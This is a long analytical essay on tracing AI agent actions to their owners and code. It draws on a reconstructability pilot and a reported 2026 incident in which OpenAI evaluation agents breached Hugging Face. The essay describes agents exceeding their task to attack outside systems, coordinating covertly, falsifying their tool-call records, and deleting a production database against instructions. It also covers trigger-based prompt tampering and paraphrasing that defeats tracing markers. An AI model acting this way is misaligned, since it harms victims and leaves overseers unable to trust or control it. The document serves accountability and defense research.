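Most vendors' development kits for building agents leave some record of what an agent did. Solozobov (2026) asked in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* how much of a single decision a later reader could recover from such records. The pilot covered Amazon's Bedrock Agents, LangSmith, Anthropic's tool use, OpenAI's Agents kit, OpenTelemetry's conventions as Google's Vertex Agent Engine uses them, and MCP.

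Solozobov's program took one example record from each. It split the record into fragments, such as messages, tool calls and state changes, put them in order, and linked each tool call to the prompt or planning step behind it. It then graded the evidence for seven properties of the decision as "full" (complete), "partial" (split or incomplete), "none" (the record has no fragment of the right type) or "hidden" (the evidence should exist somewhere, but outsiders cannot inspect it).

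| Property | Bedrock | LangSmith | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenTelemetry (Vertex) | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial |
| Policy basis (the rule applied) | Full | Full | None | Full | None | None |
| Operator identity | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | None |
| Authorization (what the agent was permitted to do) | Full | Full | Full | Full | None | Full |
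| Reasoning trace (the model's deliberation) | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Output action | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| State after the action | Full | None | Full | Full | None | Partial |
| Score | 85.7% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 85.7% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

The score counts a full grade as one, a partial grade as a half and anything else as zero, out of seven.

An investigator could recover the agent's action from every record, but could not recover the model's deliberation from any of them. The records were evenly split on whether they revealed the rule the agent was supposed to be following. Bedrock's example included a step that named the policy in force, "refund-policy-v3", whereas the records graded "none" left the policy implicit.

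Solozobov stresses that the table does not rank vendors. Each column is based on one short demonstration that ships with Solozobov's own program and uses invented values instead of real traffic. One person did the classification. A "none" could result from the vendor's kit, the way the program reads that kit's records, or something the example left out. Anyone can check the arithmetic against published checksums, but this doesn't test whether the grades make sense. Solozobov plans a larger study with two annotators and 20 to 50 real traces for each kit.

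The choice of properties is a bigger limitation than the sample for identifying the deciding code. None of the seven properties covers the harness build or the model version, so the retailer's twelve configurations could all produce records that score 85.7% and still be indistinguishable. Solozobov also graded his own record format, which includes a release manifest. It scored 85.7% too, because the scheme gives no separate credit for identifying a release.

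The pilot includes one real incident, from July 2025, in which a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Solozobov could recover the action and the operator from the public record, but not the policy or the authorization, and the score was 42.9%. The score measures what outsiders could learn about the deletion, and Replit's own logs may have contained much more.

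### What Hugging Face could see

The gap between outsiders and insiders was much wider in the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system into part of the company's production infrastructure. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and used its own AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys, which it says took hours instead of days.

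Hugging Face also made an informed guess that the harness was built on one for security research. This was close to the truth, since the agents were taking a cybersecurity test. But the company did not know which model the agents ran on, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards broken or one that anyone could download. It reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

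As in the pilot, the actions were the easiest part to recover. Hugging Face's later technical timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company recovered them from logs that the agent had left on a code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs. Victims cannot count on having such logs, because a more careful attacker might leave none.

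Not knowing the model's owner could have had serious consequences. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, says that the attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Hugging Face could not rule out that origin when it published its disclosure.

### How OpenAI found that the agents were its own

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, the company contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. Staff connected the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can exploit flaws in software, but did not yet see a link to Hugging Face.

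OpenAI found the link on 20 July. The agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account at another company. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account in its own investigation, along with the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

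The stolen credentials, the account and the hostname connected the two investigations because the same strings appeared in both companies' evidence, although nobody had designed them to identify an agent. The retailer's four logs had no common key of this kind. The matches pointed to OpenAI, but they couldn't show which of its agents or models had taken each action.

An agent identifier in each request would probably not have let Hugging Face determine immediately whose agents these were. The agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users, and some of their requests passed through other companies' services, so the immediate caller in a log could easily be an innocent third party. A harness can attach an identifier to the tool calls it sends, but not necessarily to requests that an agent's own scripts send from someone else's machine.

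OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname, or whether anyone outside OpenAI could have recognized it. If someone could have, a clue to the owner was already in the evidence, and the difficulty was finding it among thousands of events.

Outsiders still have only a rough description of the main model. In July, OpenAI attributed the incident to GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The August report calls the main model an internal research prototype that was never intended for release, so the term "pre-release" could have led readers to look for it among OpenAI's upcoming products.

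### Telling 1,200 agents apart

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behavior, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the best available account of attribution among many agents. The researchers concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through an improvised message board in an internal store of software packages. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

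Credentials did little to help investigators tell the agents apart. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single credential for the package store. OpenAI removed it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after the store was compromised. The agents that later wrote on the board still identified themselves only by names they had made up.

These names predictably caused confusion. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. A second agent with the same task later called itself PHASEONE with a different number, to distinguish itself from the first. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" for a phase of some joint project. They didn't learn until their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name, usually the second agent's.

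The transcripts were far more useful. Each contains the reasoning and tool calls of a single run, so a message found in a transcript has a known author. The investigators took 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for their origin. The agents found the exact tool call behind 93 of them. For six more, they found the likely author but not the precise action, and the last one remained unexplained.

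Some of the failures came from gaps in the transcripts. When an agent's container reset, the record of its recent activity could disappear, along with the agent's memory of it. One agent read messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending. If an investigator had asked that agent what it had done, it would have given an honest but wrong answer.

The high success rate also depended on having the right transcripts. OpenAI first provided about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later checked this set and estimated that it covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit it supplied a much larger set, chosen with a simple search for the board's location, which brought the total to about 1,300. If the investigation had ended after the second visit, most of the messages about the attack would have had no known author.

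None of the transcripts included times for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct them within the available time and computing budget. The investigators therefore estimated the times from moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for instance in the output of a command. In tests against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was about nine hours off.

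An error of 12 seconds is accurate enough for a narrative of the attack, but not for deciding who wrote what. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, an average of roughly one every six seconds, so the error would leave several possible authors for a message. The investigators could attribute messages because they had the text of both the message and the tool call. OpenTelemetry leaves out that text by default.

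In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their tool calls. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they acknowledge that a good enough falsification might leave no trace. They also had to delegate most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and caught those agents making errors. The main figures are probably about right, since OpenAI repeated part of the message tracing on a larger sample, but the details of who organized whom are less certain.

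### From the agents to their code

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran the internal research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, though they could not exclude a small contribution from other models. So an investigator with inside access could identify the model with reasonable confidence, but Hugging Face could not identify it at all, even with thousands of recorded actions.

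The model is only one part of the deciding code, and the incident provides unusually direct evidence that the other parts matter. After the attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with a production harness and system prompt instead of the light, generic prompts OpenAI uses to test research models. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. It also changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result does not show which made the difference. Still, a log that recorded only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would not distinguish the evaluation agents from a customer's far more restrained agent.

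The published breakdown sorts the agents by model, and the investigators describe the instructions only in general terms. The incident therefore gives little evidence of how hard it would be to separate two prompts or two builds of one harness, as the retailer needs to do. METR wants future investigations to go beyond the configuration. According to The Decoder, it says they should establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and then whether the behavior can be traced to particular training runs. METR expects such a full investigation to take weeks or months.

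OpenAI also had trouble finding every copy of the model. By 23 July it had reports that all workloads using that family of research models had been shut down. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. OpenAI does not explain how it missed this checkpoint earlier. It is now building tools to find and stop evaluations by workload, agent type or task. An up-to-date list of which workloads ran which checkpoints would have helped, even though the owner and the model family were already known.

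The survey figure on shared API keys that Otsuka and colleagues cite suggests that OpenAI's arrangement was common, but it is a poor measure of how many organizations would fail to attribute an action. OpenAI's workloads shared a credential, but investigators could still trace most messages to a single run because OpenAI had kept the transcripts. Attribution would be much harder for an organization with shared keys and no transcripts, and the survey figure does not distinguish organizations that keep transcripts from those that don't.

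### How much of the delay came from missing identifiers?

The Hugging Face case had several delays, with different causes:

| Period | What happened | Likely cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June to 5 July | Staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue | A decision not to stop it |
| 13 to 19 July | The attack had ended, but OpenAI had not yet noticed it | Late detection |
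| 16 to 20 July | Each company had evidence, and neither knew that it concerned the same event | No recognized link between the two sets of evidence |
| 20 July to 26 August | Investigators worked out which agents had done what | Scale, incomplete transcripts and missing times |

The alert of 27 June is the strongest evidence against blaming identifiers. It came from an earlier round of misbehavior, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. The responders worked out which evaluation was responsible and that its agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They had the attribution they needed but underestimated what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

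OpenAI treats the later delay mainly as a failure of detection. It claims that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody outside the company has tested this claim. A better agent name or version number would not have helped the team notice the behavior sooner.

Missing identifiers are a more plausible cause of the delay between 16 and 20 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion the same week it published the disclosure. If it could have clearly identified the owner from its evidence, it could have called OpenAI immediately and perhaps saved up to a week. The attack was over by then, but agents were still active inside OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, so an earlier call might have limited the damage there.

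Better records would most clearly have reduced the work in the final period. The outside researchers needed three visits, largely because the first sets of transcripts were incomplete, and they had to build their own method for dating tool calls. Timestamps on every action and a reliable link from each message to its run would have removed much of that effort, but the researchers would still have had to read and interpret more than a thousand very long transcripts.

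Late notification can have nothing to do with attribution. In a separate Australian case, an agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, and notification followed only on 10 September, twelve weeks later. Those dates do not show how much of the time was spent detecting the access, tracing it to an agent or deciding to report it. Only the time spent tracing it would count as a delay caused by missing identifiers.

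## Whether naming the owner is enough

After OpenAI acknowledged that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack were its own, outside researchers needed about five more weeks to work out which agents had done what. A skeptic could argue that this work mattered little because the public only needs a responsible owner, meaning a person or organization that pays for the harm and arranges the repair. The owner could then decide for itself what to log. By that reasoning, the retailer could leave its records as they are, because nobody doubts whose agent refunded the $4,800.

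The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that after an agent causes harm, investigators need to determine both which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted. By that standard, naming the owner is not enough. But "system" could mean the whole product, so the need to identify the code that made the decision requires a separate argument.

### The argument and its premises

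1. To correct a decision and answer for it, people need to know what produced it.
2. The names and credentials in common use each match many configurations.
3. Records that hold only names and credentials therefore omit something that people need in order to correct the decision and answer for it.

Premise 1 covers several tasks. Correcting the refund can mean recovering the money, which requires an order number and an account, or preventing another wrongful refund, which usually requires knowing the cause. Answering for the refund can mean paying for it or explaining why it happened. The premise is false for recovering the money and paying for the refund, but plausible for preventing another one and explaining what happened.

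The retailer could prevent some improper refunds without knowing which configuration requested them, by making its refund server reject every refund outside the refund window. This works only for rules that ordinary code can apply, and it doesn't fix the underlying fault. A prompt that makes the agent too generous with refunds may also make it too generous with discounts.

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had a fault of this kind in 2012, long before AI agents. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, and a technician missed one, according to an order by the SEC, the US markets regulator, quoted in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*. A flag that had once activated an old function was now supposed to call the new code, but the eighth server still had the old function, and nobody at Knight noticed. The SEC traces the trading incident of 1 August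 to this deployment and to a 2005 change that had left the old function defective. The SEC could identify the company to charge without knowing what each server was running, but Knight needed to know that to find the faulty server.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on the company. If a firm has only one build, one prompt and one model version, the agent's name is enough to identify the code behind a call until someone changes one of them.

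The conclusion follows only if the records contain nothing else that would help, such as a reliable history of which configuration each instance was running. The argument therefore supports having some reliable way to trace a tool call to the code that determined it, which need not be a digest in every log entry.

### Liability without the code

The retailer can be liable whichever of the twelve configurations acted. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call the link from an AI's action to a human principal "thin" identity. They quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who sees the key legal question as how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Owner liability also gives a company a reason to find the cause of wrongful refunds, since it pays for every one, so outsiders may not need to specify what records it keeps beyond any logging duties the law already imposes.

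Naming the owner works well when one company owns everything and pays regardless of fault, but less well when several companies supply parts of the agent. Suppose a vendor wrote a retailer's harness, the retailer wrote the prompt and a third company hosts the model. A customer can complain to the retailer, but the retailer can't tell whether it has a claim against the vendor until it knows which part failed.

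*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual IETF draft, gives an example with three owners. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user knows all three owners but can't tell whose agent was at fault, so they don't know where to ask for a refund.

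Companies may also have little incentive to keep good records. Arbel and colleagues point out that people who make or use AIs would, other things equal, prefer their agents' actions to be hard to trace to them. If a court must find negligence before it awards damages, a company with vague logs may be better off than one whose logs show that it ignored a faulty build.

Arbel and colleagues also reject owner liability as a complete solution, but for a different reason. They argue that owners may be bankrupt, abroad or unable to foresee what their agents will do, so the law should be able to sanction the agents themselves. This would require "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. Their proposed unit is the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run, and that signs each of its acts with a digital certificate.

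Thick identity would not solve the retailer's problem. An A-corp could rewrite its refund prompt and keep the same certificate, so the certificate would not show which prompt was in use. Engineers repair software by finding the faulty part, and that is reason enough to record the deciding code, whether or not agents have goals or respond to penalties.

### Assigning accountability in advance

An organization can also decide, before anything goes wrong, who will answer for an agent. Reid and colleagues propose attaching accountability to roles, such as the system's owner or the person who approves its actions, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards.

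The best support for this proposal is their account of "diffuse causation", in which harm can emerge from many steps that were each reasonable. Suppose one agent summarizes a complaint a little too sympathetically, another rates the customer as low-risk and a third pays the claim. Perfect records of the code behind each agent's decision might show no fault in any of them, but someone still has to answer for the payment.

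That is a sound reason to assign roles, but code records are still necessary. A manager who has agreed in advance to answer for refunds would still have twelve possible configurations to consider. Reid and colleagues list pre-assigned roles alongside instance identifiers and logs of the full chain of execution. They describe two other ways tracing a cause can fail. The record may have gaps, or the decisive step may be hard to find in a complete record. Better record-keeping can help with both.

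Naming an owner also requires some record-keeping. Reid and colleagues describe organizations that find the agent at fault but can't link it to a responsible person, because several people share its service account or nobody logged whose task it was doing.

Kurtz and Krawiecka would require every AI identity to have a human owner as well as a configuration-linked identifier. They warn of oversight that exists in name only. After an incident, they would identify the specific agent, reconstruct its actions and work out which controls failed before assigning accountability to an owner. Without those earlier steps, an owner can apologize and pay compensation but can't say much about what went wrong.

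### Would the code explain the decision?

A build number often lets an engineer reproduce a bug in ordinary software, but an agent's complete configuration may not be enough to reproduce a single decision, because a model's output can vary between runs. If the retailer runs the same claim through the same configuration again, the agent may refuse the refund this time.

Replaying the conversation does let the engineer measure how often the configuration fails. If the agent wrongly pays the claim in 40 of 200 replays with the new prompt and in 2 of 200 with the old one, the new prompt needs attention, even though most of its replays go well. Rare faults take more replays to detect. A configuration that fails 1% of the time would still produce no failures in 300 replays about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 clean replays are reasonable evidence of a failure rate below 1%. To show that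 the rate is below one in 10,000, the retailer would need about 30,000 clean replays. It would also need the original conversation and a model version that the provider still serves.

The input may explain a tool call better than the code does. When an agent mistakes instructions in a malicious document for its owner's, its configuration may be the same one that handled thousands of earlier claims correctly.

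Input can mislead an agent without any malice, as Reid and colleagues show with an episode from mid-2025. Four agents were organizing an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The four spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. They ran on models from different companies, so the origin of the file explains the whole search much better than a fault in one model does.

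*Operational Identity* (2026) cites several works that favor this kind of record. In one, Hu and colleagues argue that assigning responsibility requires explicit provenance (a record of where each thing came from) when harm comes from a combination that nobody designed as a whole.

The objection shows that an investigator needs the input as well as the code. With both, the retailer could run a malicious document through all twelve configurations. If only one follows the document's instructions, that configuration needs repair. If all twelve do, knowing which one paid the $4,800 adds little, and the retailer should look for every conversation that included the document. The investigator may also be able to trace the input to another agent's decision, as the empty file was traced to Claude Sonnet.

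### What each purpose requires

Much of the disagreement disappears once the purposes are separate:

| Purpose | What people need to identify |
|---|---|
| Compensation | The owner, and the part at fault if several suppliers might pay |
| Stopping the agent | An account, credential or agent that somebody can disable |
| Repair | The deciding code, and often the input |
| Recall from every customer | The deciding code and every deployment that runs it |
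| Finding other affected decisions | The deciding code or input behind each past call |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists three functions for agent identifiers and credentials: letting others verify whom they are dealing with, attributing actions to an agent or deployment, and supporting intervention when something goes wrong. An agent identifier can serve all three without being linked to a configuration, but an engineer can't tell from it which prompt to rewrite.

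The reduction in work is easiest to see in the search for other affected decisions. If the retailer issued 60,000 refunds while the twelve configurations were live, and each configuration handled an equal share, recording the configuration would cut the number to review to 5,000. This helps much less if the fault broke a simple rule, such as the refund window, because a database query can check every purchase date. It helps more when a person has to judge each case, for instance by examining a photograph of damaged goods.

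Recalls matter more for agents than for human staff. Reid and colleagues note that one flaw in an agent's specification can appear identically in every copy, so a vendor that learns of a flaw from one customer may need to warn many others.

### Tracing an agent to an unknown owner

Sometimes even the owner is unknown. A victim may have a long conversation with a scam agent without learning who runs it, while the company hosting the agent's model has the owner's account on file but doesn't know about the scam. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, first posted in May 2026) proposes a way to link the conversation to the account using canaries, which are markers that somebody plants in content the agent will read.

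1. **Plant the markers.** An authorized party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places them in a message, web page or file. One example is a made-up reference code, RMA-7T4Q19, in a support message.
2. **Ask the vendors.** The authorized party notes when the agent read the content, then sends the markers and a narrow time window to each participating model vendor.
3. **Search the logs.** Each vendor searches the model inputs from sessions active in that window.
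4. **Return the matches.** The vendor ranks the matching sessions and their accounts. It can warn or suspend an account, or give the authorized party the result for further investigation.

An exact code is enough when the owner isn't trying to hide. In the tests without evasion, a text search recovered every code planted in conversations and in the server responses of hacking challenges. On web pages, some codes could disappear when software extracted the text for the agent.

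A determined owner can paraphrase everything before it reaches the model, which destroys exact codes. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use properties that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout. The authorized party secretly picks *k* properties from a larger set of *n*, and a session matches if the vendor detects at least *m* of the *k*. The owner may know the whole set but not which *k* were picked. To be certain of avoiding a match, the owner would have to suppress *n* − *m* + 1 properties, or 28 of the 30 in the conversation tests, where *m* = 3.

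They tested these markers in three settings, each with five selected properties:

| Setting | Detected, no evasion | After general rephrasing | After rewriting aimed at the known properties | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages that an agent scrapes | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations with an agent | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

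Targeted rewriting defeats most searches in the conversation setting, but using more markers helps. With nine markers, 84.7% of marked conversations still matched after such rewriting. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages, which would make it harder for an owner's agent to run a scam.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because a vendor searches many sessions to find one. If 10,000 conversations fall within the time window, a rate of 1.5% produces about 150 false matches. A stricter setting, requiring six of nine properties, lowers the rate to 0.20%, or about 20 false matches, but finds only 79.0% of marked conversations. A match is only a lead, so a vendor shouldn't suspend an account on that basis alone.

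The test material also limits what the rates can show. A language model wrote the conversations, and the false-alarm rate for the hacking challenges comes from only 150 sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

The protocol depends heavily on the vendor, which has to keep logs linked to accounts, run the search honestly and not warn the owner. It does not cover an owner who runs a model on private machines. The authorized party must also get content in front of the agent, which is difficult if the agent chooses its own targets unpredictably. Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods can solve individual cases. They expect the protocol's advantage to be speed, once there are too many incidents to investigate separately.

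A successful trace identifies a session and an account. In the refund case, the account would belong to the retailer, which everyone already knew. The session log could help more, because it contains the model's input, including the system prompt. If it also recorded the model version, the retailer could reduce the twelve configurations to three, one for each harness build. The log couldn't narrow them further, because the vendor can't see the harness.

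### The privacy objection

Tracing on request avoids giving every agent a permanent public identifier. Flanagan worries that services could use such identifiers to connect a person's activities in different parts of life. She imagines someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a price limit and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs only some of this information. If the airline, a pharmacy and a recruitment site all received the same agent identifier, they or a data broker could combine what each knew.

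This objection applies more strongly to naming the owner everywhere than to recording the code, because an owner's identifier is meant to single somebody out, unlike most configuration digests. If an assistant has one person's private instructions, its digest could also identify that person. The harness could then keep the digest in its own log and send each service a new reference number for each call. An investigator authorized to see that log could still find the configuration.

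Several other designs reduce the linking, each at some cost:

- **A different identifier for each service.** The agent's platform can compute each identifier from a secret key, the agent's own identifier and the service's name. Two services then can't match their records by comparing identifiers, though the platform still can. Payment details or an email address may also give the person away.
- **Short-lived credentials.** The Singapore Consensus recommends time limits, and describes temporary credentials for agents that exist only briefly. These limit linking over time if each new credential also has a new identifier. The issuer has to keep a private record of who held which one, or investigators lose the trail too.
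- **Proof of a single fact.** Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let an agent prove it has sufficient funds without revealing the balance. A service could check an agent's authority in a similar way without learning whose authority it is. Somebody else would have to keep the link to the owner for use in a dispute.
- **Separate records that an auditor joins later.** In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part, and a shared trace identifier links the parts. A new trace identifier for each task would keep one purchase from leading to the next. However, the information that travels with the request can also include the person for whom the agent acts, so the design protects privacy only if the parties leave that out or disguise it.

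Hiding an agent's history can harm the people who deal with it. Reid and colleagues point out that reputation systems need persistent identities, because an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new identity. A marketplace might reasonably require each agent to keep the same identifier on its site while preventing other sites from recognizing that identifier.

The retailer has an easier choice because its refund agent acts for a company. A lasting agent identifier and a configuration digest on each call would reveal nothing about a customer's private life. The customer's shopping agent needs more protection, because it may contact the retailer, a doctor and a bank on the same afternoon.

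## Fingerprints and attestation: establishing which code ran

A configuration digest takes more work than a lasting agent identifier, which is easy to assign. The retailer has to decide which files the digest covers, keep those files, and have some reason to believe that the program it describes issued the refund.

### A manifest for the refund agent

SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic function, turns any sequence of bytes into a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing even one letter of the input gives an unrelated digest. The digest of `hello` begins with 2cf24dba, and that of `Hello` begins with 185f8db3.

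To get one value for the whole deciding code, the retailer computes a digest for each part and lists them in a manifest. For the $4,800 refund it might look like this, with invented and shortened values:

```
{
  "harness_image":    "sha256:7be1",
  "model":            "model-a-2026-05-12",
  "prompt":           "sha256:c40f",
  "settings":         "sha256:19ad",
  "tool_definitions": "sha256:e2b8"
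}
```

The harness then hashes the manifest itself, which gives, say, 9f2c. The same five lines in another order would produce a different digest, so the retailer needs a fixed rule for order, spacing and character encoding. The manifest lists the model only by name because the retailer doesn't have the model's files to hash.

Now a developer changes "must" to "should" in the prompt's instruction "You must refuse claims made after 30 days". The prompt's digest changes from c40f to 83d6, and the manifest's from 9f2c to 51ea. The other four entries stay the same, so an engineer who compares the two manifests can see that only the prompt changed. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tampered with the system prompt of a real agent whose manifest had six entries. The prompt's digest changed from c23ca1 to f957c9, and the other five still matched.

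Nobody can work backwards from 9f2c to the manifest, or from c40f to the prompt, so the retailer has to store the manifest and the prompt themselves. *AgentHub* (2025) describes a prototype registry for agents that stores each manifest as an unchangeable object under its own digest, so anyone with the digest can fetch it. The retailer needs to store its prompts, settings, tool definitions and images in the same way. If it had kept all its old files but no manifests, it could still hash every combination and look for 9f2c. With only twelve combinations this is easy, unless somebody has deleted the prompt that was used, which makes it impossible.

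A matching digest is evidence only about the components listed in the manifest. When Su and colleagues raised the temperature, which their manifest omitted, from 0 to 0.7, a third of the agent's outputs changed but every digest still matched. They also inserted an instruction through the chat template, the code that formats messages for the model, which changed 77.5% of outputs, again without a mismatch.

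Many prompts are templates that the harness fills in with a customer's name or order history, so the retailer could hash either the template or the filled-in text. The template's digest is the same for every call that uses it, so it is useful for grouping refunds. The digest of the filled-in text differs in almost every conversation, but it would reveal an instruction that somebody had inserted between the template and the model. The retailer could put the template's digest in the manifest and log the filled-in text's digest with each call.

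### Could tests of behavior replace the digest?

Su and colleagues prove a limit on how well an engineer can identify an agent's configuration from its behavior alone. Let ε be the average difference between the original and altered configurations' output distributions on the test inputs, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. After *N* test conversations, a test's probability of flagging the altered configuration can exceed its probability of flagging the original by at most *Nε*. With ε = 0.001, 100 conversations give a difference of at most 0.1. If ε = 0, no number of conversations can distinguish the two configurations.

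The case of ε = 0 is realistic. Su and colleagues added a harmful instruction to an agent's prompt and made it take effect only when the input contained a particular trigger. The altered agent made the same decisions as the original on every ordinary test, but on 58 inputs that contained the trigger, 81% of its outputs were harmful.

They also report that stronger judges missed more tampering. Simple rule-based scoring accepted 88.6% of outputs from altered agents, and a judge built on GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1%. Part of the increase is because the GPT-5-nano judge was more lenient in general, as it also accepted more outputs from the unaltered agent (99.7% against 97.6%). Comparing manifests caught every change in the main study, but by design, every change affected a part that the manifest covered. The tasks were synthetic and the agents ran on fairly small models, but the bound doesn't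 depend on either.

The retailer therefore still needs a record from the day of the refund to establish which configuration was running.

### Who vouches for the digest?

An entry that pairs the refund with 9f2c could rest on evidence of very different strength:

| Claim | Who produces the evidence | Whom an investigator has to trust | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reported this digest | The harness | Anyone who can change the harness | Whatever the harness doesn't hash |
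| The deployment platform recorded this digest | The system that starts the harness | The platform's administrators | Files that the harness loads later |
| An identity system or a processor attested to this digest | A program or chip outside the harness | The identity system's operator or the chip's maker | Files that the harness loads after the check |

A self-reported digest can be wrong by accident, for instance if the harness hashes the prompt file on disk while still using an older copy in memory. It can also be deliberately falsified. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a tool that records installed agent definitions in a file and stamps the file with a secret key. By default, any program running under the same user account can read that key and forge the stamp, so the paper claims only that the stamp detects accidents, such as a bad merge of two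 edits.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes an "algorithmic fingerprint" that contains a model hash and a version tag, and argues that a regulator who had approved version 2.1 would notice a mismatch if the agent were secretly running 3.0-beta. That works only if the tag comes from the running software, because an operator who wanted to hide the newer version could otherwise leave the old tag in place.

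The retailer mixed up its builds and prompts by accident, so self-reported digests would probably resolve the confusion. A retailer that buys its agent from a vendor needs stronger evidence, because the vendor may have to pay if its harness was at fault and may therefore misreport what ran.

Records from the deployment platform are an easy improvement. Kubernetes, a common system for running packaged programs, records the digest of the image used for each running copy. A bug in the harness can't corrupt this record, but like any image digest, it doesn't cover prompts loaded later.

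### Build provenance

The digest 7be1 identifies a harness image, but an engineer also needs the source code that went into it. Build provenance is a signed statement, normally from the service that built the image, linking its digest to a source revision and build instructions.

The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specification grades such statements. Its first build level requires provenance to exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires that service to keep its signing keys out of reach of the build steps it runs. A related framework, in-toto, defines formats for signed statements about each step in producing software. A company can use these statements to show, for example, that it packaged the same code it tested.

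Recording the exact source revision is useful even without a signature. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the architecture of 13 coding agents and gives each one's commit hash, an identifier computed from the state of the source. Readers can therefore check the paper's claims against the code it describes, even if the projects have since changed.

Su and colleagues rank build provenance above a self-reported manifest and below attestation. The ranking is a little misleading, because provenance shows how an image was built, not whether it handled a particular call. Proof that a build service produced image 7be1 in May is no evidence that 7be1 handled a refund in July. The retailer needs one record to connect the refund to the image and another to connect the image to its source. A prompt typed into a dashboard has no build, though the retailer could send its prompts through the same release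 process and have that process sign their digests.

### Workload identity with SPIFFE

SPIFFE is a standard for giving running programs identities that other programs can verify. A program presents a signed document called an SVID, which contains a SPIFFE ID such as `spiffe://shop.example/support-router`. The core specification requires only the ID and a signature, and the administrator decides what the ID's path means.

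An administrator can make this identity conditional on a code digest. SPIRE, the reference implementation of SPIFFE, runs a helper program on each machine. The helper inspects any process that requests an identity, collects facts about it called selectors, and issues the SVID only if the selectors match a rule. SPIRE's *Agent plugin* page for Unix systems lists the selector `unix:sha256`, the digest of the program's executable file. It is off by default.

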